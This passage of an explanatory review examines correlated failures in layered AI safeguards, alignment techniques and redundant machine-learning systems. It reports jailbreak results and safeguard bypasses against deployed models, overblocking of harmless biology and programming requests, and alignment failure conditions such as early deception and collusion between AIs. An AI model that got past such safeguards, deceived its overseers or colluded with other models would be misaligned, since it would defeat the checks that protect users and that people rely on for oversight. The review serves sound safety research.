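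The last design partly avoids this trade-off by averaging the scores of the probe and the stronger classifier once the probe has flagged an exchange, so a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same test data, which favours the combinations slightly, though equal weights did almost as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites other research in which a probe followed by a language-model classifier kept most of the classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

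Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The new rate is about a third lower than the rate for the version of the two-classifier design in the table.

### False alarms and blind spots in use

A company can reduce the risk of missing harmful requests by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says Anthropic made it larger than ever for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

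In biology, the safety margin can block many harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier reduced such switches by about 85%. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

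Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation after it replies. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The model is checking its own work, so a request that misled it once may mislead it again. The comparison can't count misuse that both Claude and the classifier miss. Even so, the assessments revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is direct evidence that this layer adds to the others.

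Outside tests show that complete systems differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. These results don't show how much each layer of safeguards contributed.

Other researchers have defeated layered pipelines, and single classifiers can have gaps that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked mathematically for gaps in three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. They enclosed the internal representations of known toxic prompts in a region and checked whether each classifier would flag every point inside it. All three missed some points, so none is guaranteed to flag everything in the region. This doesn't prove that attackers could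 exploit the gaps, because some of the missed points may not correspond to any text a person could write.

### Can alignment techniques fail together too?

Defence in depth can also mean combining several ways of training or designing an AI system to behave well. Dung and Mai compare seven of these alignment techniques:

- **RLHF** trains a model on human ratings of its outputs.
- **RLAIF** uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles.
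- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.
- **Debate** has AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

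For each technique, they ask whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. They answer from published research and their own reasoning, without running experiments. One condition, emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking no easier than doing | Training generalises badly |
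|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

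RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. All three methods fit the usual way of training language models and depend on someone judging outputs correctly. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three is risky. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, two methods whose only shared failure mode is bad generalisation. In the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes, but Scientist AI would be expensive, and nobody knows whether it can be combined with current training methods.

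The table can't show how likely techniques are to fail together, because a "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising, and the table has a "yes" for two techniques under it. If each technique then fails 20% of the time, independently, both fail in 0.4% of cases overall, but if each always fails, both fail in 10%.

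Some entries in the table are also uncertain. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting those two would raise its number of failure modes from two to four. They call their analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete. For example, several oversight methods depend on models writing readable reasoning, a possible common cause of failure that has no column in the table.

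The analysis gives a good reason not to multiply the techniques' failure rates as if they were independent, and it suggests which combinations researchers should test. It can't support a numerical estimate of risk or show that two techniques with different entries would fail independently.

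## Can models be trained to fail differently?

In most systems described so far, the parts differ only because different people built them or because they see different information. A developer who trains several models can also explicitly train them to differ. Most experiments of this kind use small image classifiers, which take little compute to train in groups and are easy to attack.

### What a new random seed changes

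The easiest way to get several models is to train one design several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the resulting models may give different answers on borderline examples. Averaging their outputs removes some of the errors they don't share. But the data, labels and training goal stay the same, so every model can learn the same misleading pattern.

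Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *DVERGE* that this helps little against attacks. They trained groups of ResNet-20s, a small network design, on CIFAR-10 and averaged each group's predicted probabilities. The attacker used other groups trained the same way to make altered images, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group of three networks classified 93.9% of ordinary images correctly, but only 9.6% of the altered ones. Adding five more networks raised these figures only to 94.4% and 9.7%.

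How much a new random seed changes a model's failures probably depends on the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks rarely transferred between networks trained with different seeds unless the input features were strongly correlated.

### Average error minus disagreement

In 1995 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published a formula that shows when disagreement helps. Suppose several models each predict a number, fᵢ, and the system outputs their average, f̄. If the right answer is y, then:

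(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

When a system averages its members' outputs, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared difference between each member's output and the system's. Each member's error can be written as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), where fᵢ is the member's output, f̄ is the system's output and y is the correct value. When this is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero.

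Here are three pairs of predictions when the right answer is 20:

| Predictions | Average prediction | Members' average squared error | Disagreement | System's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 24 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 and 27 | 21 | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| 23 and 25 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The second pair disagrees much more than the first, but its members are also less accurate, which exactly cancels the benefit to the system. In the third pair, both models' estimates are too high, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

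Yong Liu and Xin Yao turned this idea into a training method, negative correlation learning, in 1999. Apart from a scaling factor, each model minimises:

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

With λ at 0, the models train separately. With λ at 1, their average loss is exactly the system's squared error, so training rewards disagreement only as far as it improves the average prediction. Above 1, training rewards disagreement even when it doesn't improve the average prediction. At λ = 1.5, for instance, the second pair in the table has a lower loss than the first, although its average prediction is no better.

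The formula covers averaged predictions scored by squared error, but not majority votes or vetoes, where the result depends on which failures overlap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical problem with classification. Modern networks classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so making their errors on those examples more diverse means making some networks misclassify examples that every network had classified correctly.

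### Different second choices

Pang and colleagues therefore train the networks to differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, a network might assign 90% to "dog" and divide the remaining 10% among the other nine classes. If one network gives the largest share of that 10% to "cat" and another gives it to "horse", an attack that makes the first answer "cat" may not do the same to the second.

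Their method, ADP, minimises:

sum of the members' ordinary losses − α·H − β·log(D)

D measures how much the wrong-class probabilities differ between networks. The method scales each network's list of these probabilities to length 1 and computes the squared volume that the lists span. D is 0 if two networks have the same list, and 1 if no two networks put any probability on the same wrong class. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that D has no effect without H, because training would then give the right class all the probability and leave none for the wrong classes.

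They report that ADP improves resistance to attacks while keeping accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy claim held up fairly well in tests by Yang and colleagues, where ADP lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The claim about resistance did not hold up. Between 60% and 70% of attacks on one ADP network also fooled another. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that other researchers ran the attacks for more iterations and found the defence weaker than first reported. In *TRS* (2021), attacks aimed at the whole ensemble, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, reduced ADP's accuracy to 9.0% after 50 steps and 2.9% after 1,000.

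ADP probably failed because it only shapes predictions on unaltered images. Two networks can have different second choices for a picture of a dog and still both respond to the same tiny change to the picture.

### Different directions of attack

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) addressed the effect of small changes directly. A network's gradient measures how quickly the network's error rises as each pixel gets brighter. Attackers follow the gradient to find harmful changes, so if two networks have similar gradients, a change that harms one will probably harm the other.

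Their training loss adds a penalty for similar gradients:

average ordinary loss + λ·log(sum over pairs of e^c)

Here c is the cosine similarity of a pair's gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The most similar pair contributes most to the penalty.

In an ensemble of five ResNet-20s, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under the most damaging of five transferred attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88.9% to 84.0%. An existing method, which trains the networks on images altered to fool another, fixed network, did better on both measures, scoring 65.9% under attack and 87.9% on ordinary images. Combining the two methods raised accuracy under attack to 71.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 84.7%, so the penalty was more useful as an addition to the existing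 method than as a replacement for it. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test attacks aimed directly at the ensemble.

Geometry limits how far this approach can go. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but three can't all oppose one another. The lowest similarity that every pair among n gradients can share is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. Adam and Speciel (2020) point out in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* that the goal for a large group is therefore close to making all the gradients perpendicular. They expect separately trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients already, in which case the penalty would add little.

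*PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) gives a contrary example. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had nearly parallel gradients for a picture of a frog, though one picture isn't enough to settle the question. The paper's method penalises similar gradients at every layer of the networks instead of only at the output.

Even perpendicular gradients leave an attacker a way to harm every network at once, as with the digit classifiers whose weights were unrelated.

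### Different fragile patterns

Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, tries to make networks rely on different fragile patterns, the details that people overlook and small changes can reverse. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a picture of a ship and a picture of a dog.
2. Alter the ship slightly until network A's internal activity resembles its response to the dog. The picture still looks like a ship, but it now contains patterns that A associates with dogs.
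3. Train the other networks to label the altered picture "ship".
4. Do the same with each of the other networks in A's place.

DVERGE trains each network with the ordinary classification loss on pictures altered to fool the other networks, keeping the original labels. A network can reduce this loss by not relying on the patterns that the others use. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses pictures altered to fool the network itself, which pushes it away from fragile patterns altogether. DVERGE lets each network keep some of these patterns, which help with accuracy on ordinary images.

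When attacks changed pixels by up to 0.03, only 3% to 6% of those that fooled one network in a group of three also fooled another. Larger groups were less predictable. When Yang and colleagues trained a group of five with larger alterations, 79% of the attacks on one network also fooled a specific other network in the group. They could not explain this and used smaller alterations for groups of five.

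### Why dissimilar gradients do not prevent transfer

A gradient describes how a model responds to very small changes to an image. An attack makes larger changes, and the gradients may be different there. For example, two zigzag decision boundaries could run side by side, with one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. They would be perpendicular almost everywhere but never far apart, so an attack that crossed one and went slightly further would also cross the other.

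*TRS* makes this argument precise with an upper limit on the chance that an attack makes two networks give the same chosen wrong answer. In simplified notation, the limit is:

(r₁ + r₂) / (m − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

- **r₁ and r₂** are the networks' average losses on ordinary images.
- **m** is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's chosen answer before the attack.
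- **ε** is the size of the attack.
- **B** is the largest length that either gradient can have.
- **S** is the highest similarity between the two gradients.
- **β** limits how fast the gradients can change from one image to another nearby. A network with a low β is called smooth.

The limit applies only while the denominator is positive. In this formula, the similarity of the gradients has a fairly small effect. Making identical gradients perpendicular changes S from 1 to 0, which lowers the factor in the large brackets from 2 to 1.71. Shortening the gradients by 15% would improve the limit just as much, even if they stayed identical.

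The TRS training method therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One is the absolute value of the gradients' cosine similarity, which favours perpendicular gradients over opposite ones. The other is the greatest gradient length that a search can find near each training image, which encourages smoothness. The researchers also tried each penalty alone, attacking the whole ensemble directly:

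| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Similarity penalty only | Smoothness penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, changes up to 0.04 | 35.0% | 9.3% | 24.9% |
| 50 steps, changes up to 0.02 | 0.0% | 13.8% | 15.1% |

Someone who had tested only the one-step attack would have chosen the similarity penalty, which gave no protection against the 50-step attack. Nearly all of TRS's accuracy against the 50-step attack came from smoothness, which is a property of each network rather than a difference between them, so TRS works only partly by making networks fail differently.

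### Transferred attacks, direct attacks and adversarial training

Yang and colleagues compared most of these methods in one set of tests, using ensembles of three ResNet-20s. For the transferred attacks, they used other ensembles to make 30 altered versions of every image, and counted the defense as successful on an image only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly. For the direct attacks, the attacker knew everything about the defended ensemble.

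| Training method | Ordinary images | Transferred attack, up to 0.03 | Direct attack, up to 0.01 | Direct attack, up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |

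DVERGE almost stopped attacks from transferring between its own networks, but a direct attack of the same size still defeated the ensemble on about 98% of images. Using eight networks raised accuracy to 65.0% under the transferred attack and 10.7% under the larger direct attack, but three adversarially trained networks still did much better under direct attack. Training three networks with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, almost as long as adversarial training (11.5 hours) and far longer than ordinary training (one hour).

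The results for transferred attacks assume that the attacker develops them on ordinarily trained networks. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker train new ensembles with the same defence, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for DVERGE and from 39.8% to 13.8% for the gradient penalty. Publishing a method can therefore remove much of its protection, even if the trained networks stay secret.

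*TRS* reports that its method scored 65.8% under transferred attacks of up to 0.03, compared with 49.8% for DVERGE, and 50.5% under direct attacks of up to 0.01, compared with 37.1%. *TRS* calls the loss of accuracy on ordinary images slight, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.7%, which more than doubles the error rate. When the direct attacks ran for 1,000 steps instead of 50, the scores fell only to 50.2% for TRS and 35.7% for DVERGE, so their modest protection against small changes probably wasn't due to stopping the attack too early.

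*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested systems that pick one member network at random for each input instead of averaging the members' predictions. None of the individual ADP, DVERGE or TRS networks was robust. An attack designed for random selection did much better against DVERGE and TRS than a standard strong attack. This doesn't contradict the earlier results for averaged predictions, but a developer who switched to random selection couldn't rely on them.

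Adversarial training and diversity can complement each other, as the last row of the table shows. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on ordinary images and slightly better against transferred attacks and small direct ones, but worse against larger direct attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since networks that use some of their capacity for fragile patterns have less left for robust ones.

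In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) combine the two in another way. They argue that reducing transfer isn't enough, because one confidently wrong network can dominate an average. Suppose network A gives the right class 60% and a wrong class 40%, while network B gives them 10% and 90%. On average, the wrong class wins by 65% to 35%. If B instead spread its probability evenly over ten classes, the right class would win by 35% to 25%. So when an attack on A also fools B, the method trains A to answer correctly and B to be uncertain.

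The shared weaknesses that Awad and colleagues found in hardened networks in 2025 are another reason not to rely on adversarial training alone.

### Training models to disagree on unfamiliar data

Accidental failures often come from a misleading cue. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can classify every training photograph correctly using either the animal or the ground. If the ground is easier to learn, networks trained from different seeds will probably all use it, and all will misclassify a cow on a beach.

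The training labels can't distinguish the two methods, but unlabelled photographs can if some show cows on sand or camels on grass. Two training techniques from 2022 use such photographs to train models that all answer correctly on the labelled data but differ from each other on the unlabelled data.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues' D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree*, trains models one after another. If the first model gives "cow" a probability p₁ on an unlabelled photograph and the second gives it p₂, the second model's extra loss is:

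−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models disagree if each picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If the first model gives "cow" 90%, the second model's loss is 1.71 if it also gives 90% and 0.20 if it gives 10%. When the first model has learned to rely on the ground, the second can lower its loss by relying on the animal. In one D-BAT experiment, each training image contained an easy digit and a harder picture that both predicted the label. The first model relied on the digit, and the second, trained with D-BAT, used the picture.

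DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several output layers on top of one shared network. Training minimises the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data (how much one answer reveals about another), which makes the answers statistically independent instead of opposite. A further term in the training objective keeps each output layer from giving the same answer to every example. The developer then labels a few of the unlabelled examples and keeps the output layer that does best on them.

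That last step shows why DivDis doesn't by itself produce a good backup. It trains output layers to give independent answers, but a backup needs independent errors. Suppose half of the unlabelled photographs show cows, and one output layer classifies every photograph correctly. Any output layer whose answers are independent of the first one's will then be right only half the time. Two accurate models have to agree often, because both are usually right.

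Disagreement can still serve as a warning. If one model relies on the animal and another on the ground, they will agree on familiar photographs and disagree on a cow at the beach, so the system can send that photograph to a person. Training models to differ in this way requires unlabelled data in which the two cues conflict. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tests a simpler approach that pushes networks' outputs apart on images of random noise. This avoids the need to collect unusual photographs, but noise contains neither animals nor sand, so it puts little pressure on the networks to learn different cues.

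### Language models and their checkers

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on text. The task was to classify how two sentences relate, with negation words as a misleading sign of contradiction. Classification offers a fixed set of answers to disagree about, but models that write long answers can differ in wording and still make the same mistake.

Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of reward models as small additions to one language model, with an extra training term that pushes the additions' weights apart. They report that disagreement within the ensemble was a useful sign of uncertainty and that penalising it reduced overoptimisation. But different weights don't guarantee different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained reward models differed in all their weights and still shared a bias towards formulaic answers.

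Training for disagreement could in principle target a reward model's bias toward long answers. If good answers in the preference data also tend to be long, one model might learn to reward length and another correctness. The two would then score long wrong answers and short correct ones differently. The developer would still have to find out which model was rewarding correctness, and the method would not help if every long answer in the unlabelled data were also correct.

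*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) started with copies of one language model and trained each on different data from discussions among them. Some copies generated answers and others criticised those answers. The copies kept more varied reasoning and went on improving for more rounds than a single model trained on its own output. Varied reasoning may make failures less correlated, but this result doesn't directly show that it does. Nogueira and colleagues found in 2026 that asking a model for an unconventional program barely changed where it failed, so differences in how answers look can be a poor guide to whether failures differ.

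### Does forced disagreement cost accuracy?

Pang and colleagues' objection to diversifying errors is correct only beyond a certain point. Whenever two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of inputs on which they disagree.

Two models that each fail on 10% of yes-or-no questions never disagree if they fail on the same questions. They disagree on 18% of questions if their failures are independent, and on 20% if they never fail together. Training could move them from always failing together to never failing together without making either model less accurate. But if training forced them to disagree on 40% of questions, their average error rate would be at least 20%.

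Adam and Speciel give an extreme example of diversity without accuracy, in which each of ten classifiers always answers with a different one of ten classes. No attack can fool all ten, because one is always right, and they score perfectly on the paper's measure of gradient diversity. But the ensemble is useless, because its answers are the same for every input.

In the experiments, greater diversity came with lower accuracy on ordinary images. The error rate rose from 6.1% with ordinary training to 7.2% with ADP, 8.7% with DVERGE and 11.7% with the gradient penalty. Adversarial training raised it to 22.8%, so DVERGE reduced accuracy far less than that defence did.

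Whether training against attacks is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur and what the attacker knows. Suppose some of the images a system receives are transferred attacks with changes of up to 0.03. According to Yang and colleagues' figures for three networks, ordinary training gives the highest overall accuracy if attacks make up less than about 5% of the images, DVERGE does between 5% and 29%, and DVERGE with adversarial training does above that. If the attacks are direct, ordinary training is most accurate up to about 22%, and above that the best choice always includes adversarial training, so DVERGE alone is never the best choice. These thresholds count every error equally, so an operator for whom even one successful attack is unacceptable should use adversarial training at a much lower share of attacks.

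## Which designs and choices of components make failures differ?

Most developers can't retrain their models to fail differently. They take existing models and connect them to sensors, documents and tools, so they have to look for parts that already differ in some useful way. These are the main options:

| What differs between the parts | Common cause this can remove | Common causes that remain |
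|---|---|---|
| Developer, base model or network design | Faults specific to one company's training or one design | Overlapping training data, missing information |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Labelling rules that both data sets follow |
| Input or sensor | A blocked lens, a broken sensor, a bad viewpoint | Conditions that affect both sensors, software that combines their signals |
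| Information and tools | A fact that one part doesn't know | Mistakes in the documents or tools |
| Method of reaching the answer | Misconceptions typical of learned models | A wrong specification, a false measurement that every method uses |

### Choosing models by how they write

Company names are a poor guide to diversity, and Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from pairing models of different families. A buyer could compare models' errors directly, but that requires test questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou test a method that doesn't need such questions. It compares how models write, on the theory that models that produce text in similar ways also make similar mistakes.

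1. Each of 38 models answers 100 open-ended prompts 50 times.
2. A compression program shortens each response, and also shortens pairs of responses from two models to the same prompt, joined into one text. If the responses take up C(x) and C(y) bytes alone and C(xy) bytes together, their distance is (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger. With 400 and 500 bytes alone and 700 together, the distance is 0.6. If the texts had no patterns in common, they would take up 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.
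3. Two responses can look similar just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the bytes of every response 20 times and measure the distances again. For each prompt, they then use the shuffled distances to predict the real ones.
4. The real distance minus the predicted one, averaged over all the prompts, is the pair's score. A high score means that the two models' texts have less structure in common than their lengths and characters would suggest.

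The same models also answered ten benchmarks, five times each. Pairs with higher scores gave the same wrong answer less often, after the researchers allowed for chance, accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. It is weak, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. The shuffling was essential, because without that correction, pairs with a larger distance shared slightly more wrong answers.

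Even a weak signal can help in choosing among many combinations. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of similar accuracy. Under a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the others' 12.7. They gave only slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because they reached a majority less often.

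The researchers used separate questions to pick the best model in each diverse group, and that model was right 84.7% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.4% of the time, or 78.1% if the most common answer won without needing a majority. The method therefore helps someone who has to use a vote, but someone who can identify the best model would do better using that model alone.

### Different networks for the same picture

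Several groups have applied N-version programming to machine vision by running different networks on the same picture. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) describes a small experiment that paired two network designs to read handwritten digits. A fully connected network misread 1.6% of the digits and a convolutional one misread 0.42%. Both gave the same wrong answer on 0.19% of the digits, compared with 1.12% for two versions of the fully connected network that differed only in numerical precision. Changing the design reduced shared errors, but independent failures would have coincided on less than 0.01% of digits. The mixed pair also disagreed on 1.6% of digits, and a system using it would need another way to choose an answer for those.

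In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks of different designs, all trained on the same photographs of traffic signs. Combining them gained almost nothing on unaltered photographs. The best single network, EfficientNetB0, was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 97.9% for a majority vote and 98.3% for an average of the networks' probabilities.

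The gains looked larger under attack. The researchers tested an average that gave more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Under a strong attack, this average was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% to 56.8% for the single networks.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. In a simpler weighted vote, EfficientNetB0 apparently held more than half of the total weight, so the vote should always have matched that network's answer. On unaltered photographs, their results were identical. Under attack, however, the vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 alone 55.5%, so the combined systems and the single networks were probably tested on different altered photographs. Compared with the vote's 60.7%, the weighted average gained only 1.5 points.

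How a system handles disagreement between its components can matter more for safety than its accuracy. When its three networks all gave different answers, the majority-vote system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them. Under the same attack, the majority-vote system made 338 dangerous mistakes and the simpler weighted vote made 62, although the two were about equally accurate. A designer should choose a safe fallback, such as slowing the car down.

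Models with related designs tend to fail together more often. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. Three detectors from the YOLO family failed together on 13.1% of the objects, while the best mixed trio failed together on 5.4%.

These figures count false detections as well as missed objects, which can make a poor detector look useful. Suppose one detector misses two of ten objects, and a second misses the same two and also reports ten objects that aren't there. The rate of shared failures falls from two out of ten items to two out of 20, even though the second detector found nothing new.

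### Different training data

Separate training data can keep a mislabelled or missing example from affecting every part. But two data sets from the same source don't provide much diversity. Doran and Reif split 60,000 digit images in half and trained two identical networks, one on each half. Together the networks were right on 99.57% of test digits, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images. Both halves came from the same collection, so any systematic labelling mistake would have been in both. The traffic-sign and object-detection experiments didn't vary the training data, so they don't show what substantially different data would achieve.

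Retraining can also change which failures two parts share. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that classified internet traffic as normal or as an attack, using twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 cases that it had previously got right, nearly half of its remaining errors.

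This could happen in a car too. Retraining a camera network might make it more accurate overall but worse at recognising an obstacle that another sensor misses. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't observe this in a vehicle, but their result is a good reason to test the whole system again after retraining any part of it.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

The easiest way to give components different inputs is to alter the original one. Doran and Reif took 11 pictures of the digit 8 that a network had misread and rotated each through a full circle. The network recognised each one at some angle. But in use, the network would give different answers at different angles, and users wouldn't know which to trust.

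Adding similar cameras also has limits. Nagao and Machida compared five detectors on one camera's images with one detector on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The original detector and camera failed on 19.4% of objects. With five cameras, the detector missed 9.7% of objects in every camera's images. With five detectors, all of them missed 4.4%. Adding one other detector reduced these shared failures as much as adding four cameras.

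The side cameras also made the combined output worse. When the system kept only objects that at least half of the versions found, its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.52 with one camera to 0.37 with five. Four detectors together scored 0.61, slightly above the best single detector's 0.59. The test was unfair to the side cameras, because the researchers scored them on what the central camera could see.

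Sensors that work on different physical principles can have failures that overlap less. A camera records colour and can read signs, but it needs light. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog much better than light does, but it gives a coarser picture. Low sun may blind the camera without affecting the other two, but thick fog can impair both the camera and the lidar.

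Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 30% in fog, and 2% of driving takes place in fog. Within each kind of weather they fail independently. Each sensor then misses about 0.7% of obstacles overall, and both miss 0.18%, which is 37 times what independence would predict. A third sensor could be either of these:

| Third sensor | Obstacles it misses on its own | Obstacles all three miss |
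|---|---|---|
| Another lidar, also impaired by fog | 0.7% | 0.054% |
| A radar that misses 2% in any weather | 2% | 0.0036% |

The radar is the less accurate sensor, but it reduces shared misses 15 times as much as the second lidar would.

Other design decisions can undo this separation. If people label objects in camera images and developers reuse those labels to train the networks that interpret lidar and radar data, a cyclist hidden in shadow may count as background for all three networks. Each network could then learn to ignore such cyclists even when its own sensor picks them up clearly.

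Fusion software, which combines the signals, is another possible common cause of failure. An error in its clock or in a sensor's recorded position can misplace objects detected by every channel. The software can also make one channel depend on another. Bloomfield and colleagues studied a self-driving golf cart that relied mainly on lidar for distance, but only while the camera's object detector recognised a vehicle. In the laboratory, the detector often classified a printed picture of a car as a bed. With such a rule, the cart might not use a correct lidar measurement of the distance to a car if the detector misclassified the car.

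The golf cart's designers also had to decide what to do when its two distance measurements disagreed. Two channels can't produce a majority, so the designers trusted the lidar more and used the stereo camera to check it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend separate channels with sensors from different manufacturers, but warn against assuming that the channels fail independently.

### Different information and tools

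Two copies of the same model can fail on different questions if only one has the relevant document. A checker can also use a calculator or run code when the generator answered from memory.

Giving every part the same tool adds a common cause of failure. If five models use one search engine and its top result is wrong, all five may repeat the mistake. An attacker who plants instructions on that page can reach all five at once. A designer could have one part work from a report and another from the raw data behind it, but an error in the raw data would still affect both.

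### Simple monitors for complex systems

A monitor can use a completely different method from the system it checks. Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second. After a command to brake, the car would travel 10 metres in the half second before the brakes respond, then another 25 metres before stopping. A monitor with its own lidar therefore brakes whenever an obstacle ahead is within 35 metres. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the obstacle, so it can't make the network's recognition errors. The rule is also short enough for engineers to prove that the monitor's code follows it for every possible input.

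Such a proof assumes that the lidar measures distance correctly and that the brakes work as expected, which they may not on ice. The golf cart had a monitor of this kind, a lidar that covered the camera's blind spot and overrode the driving software if anything came too close. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, a problem that hadn't appeared in the simulator.

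The cart also stopped completely after any brake signal, even a false one. Bloomfield and colleagues propose braking only after several signals in a row, which would reduce false alarms but delay braking when the danger is real.

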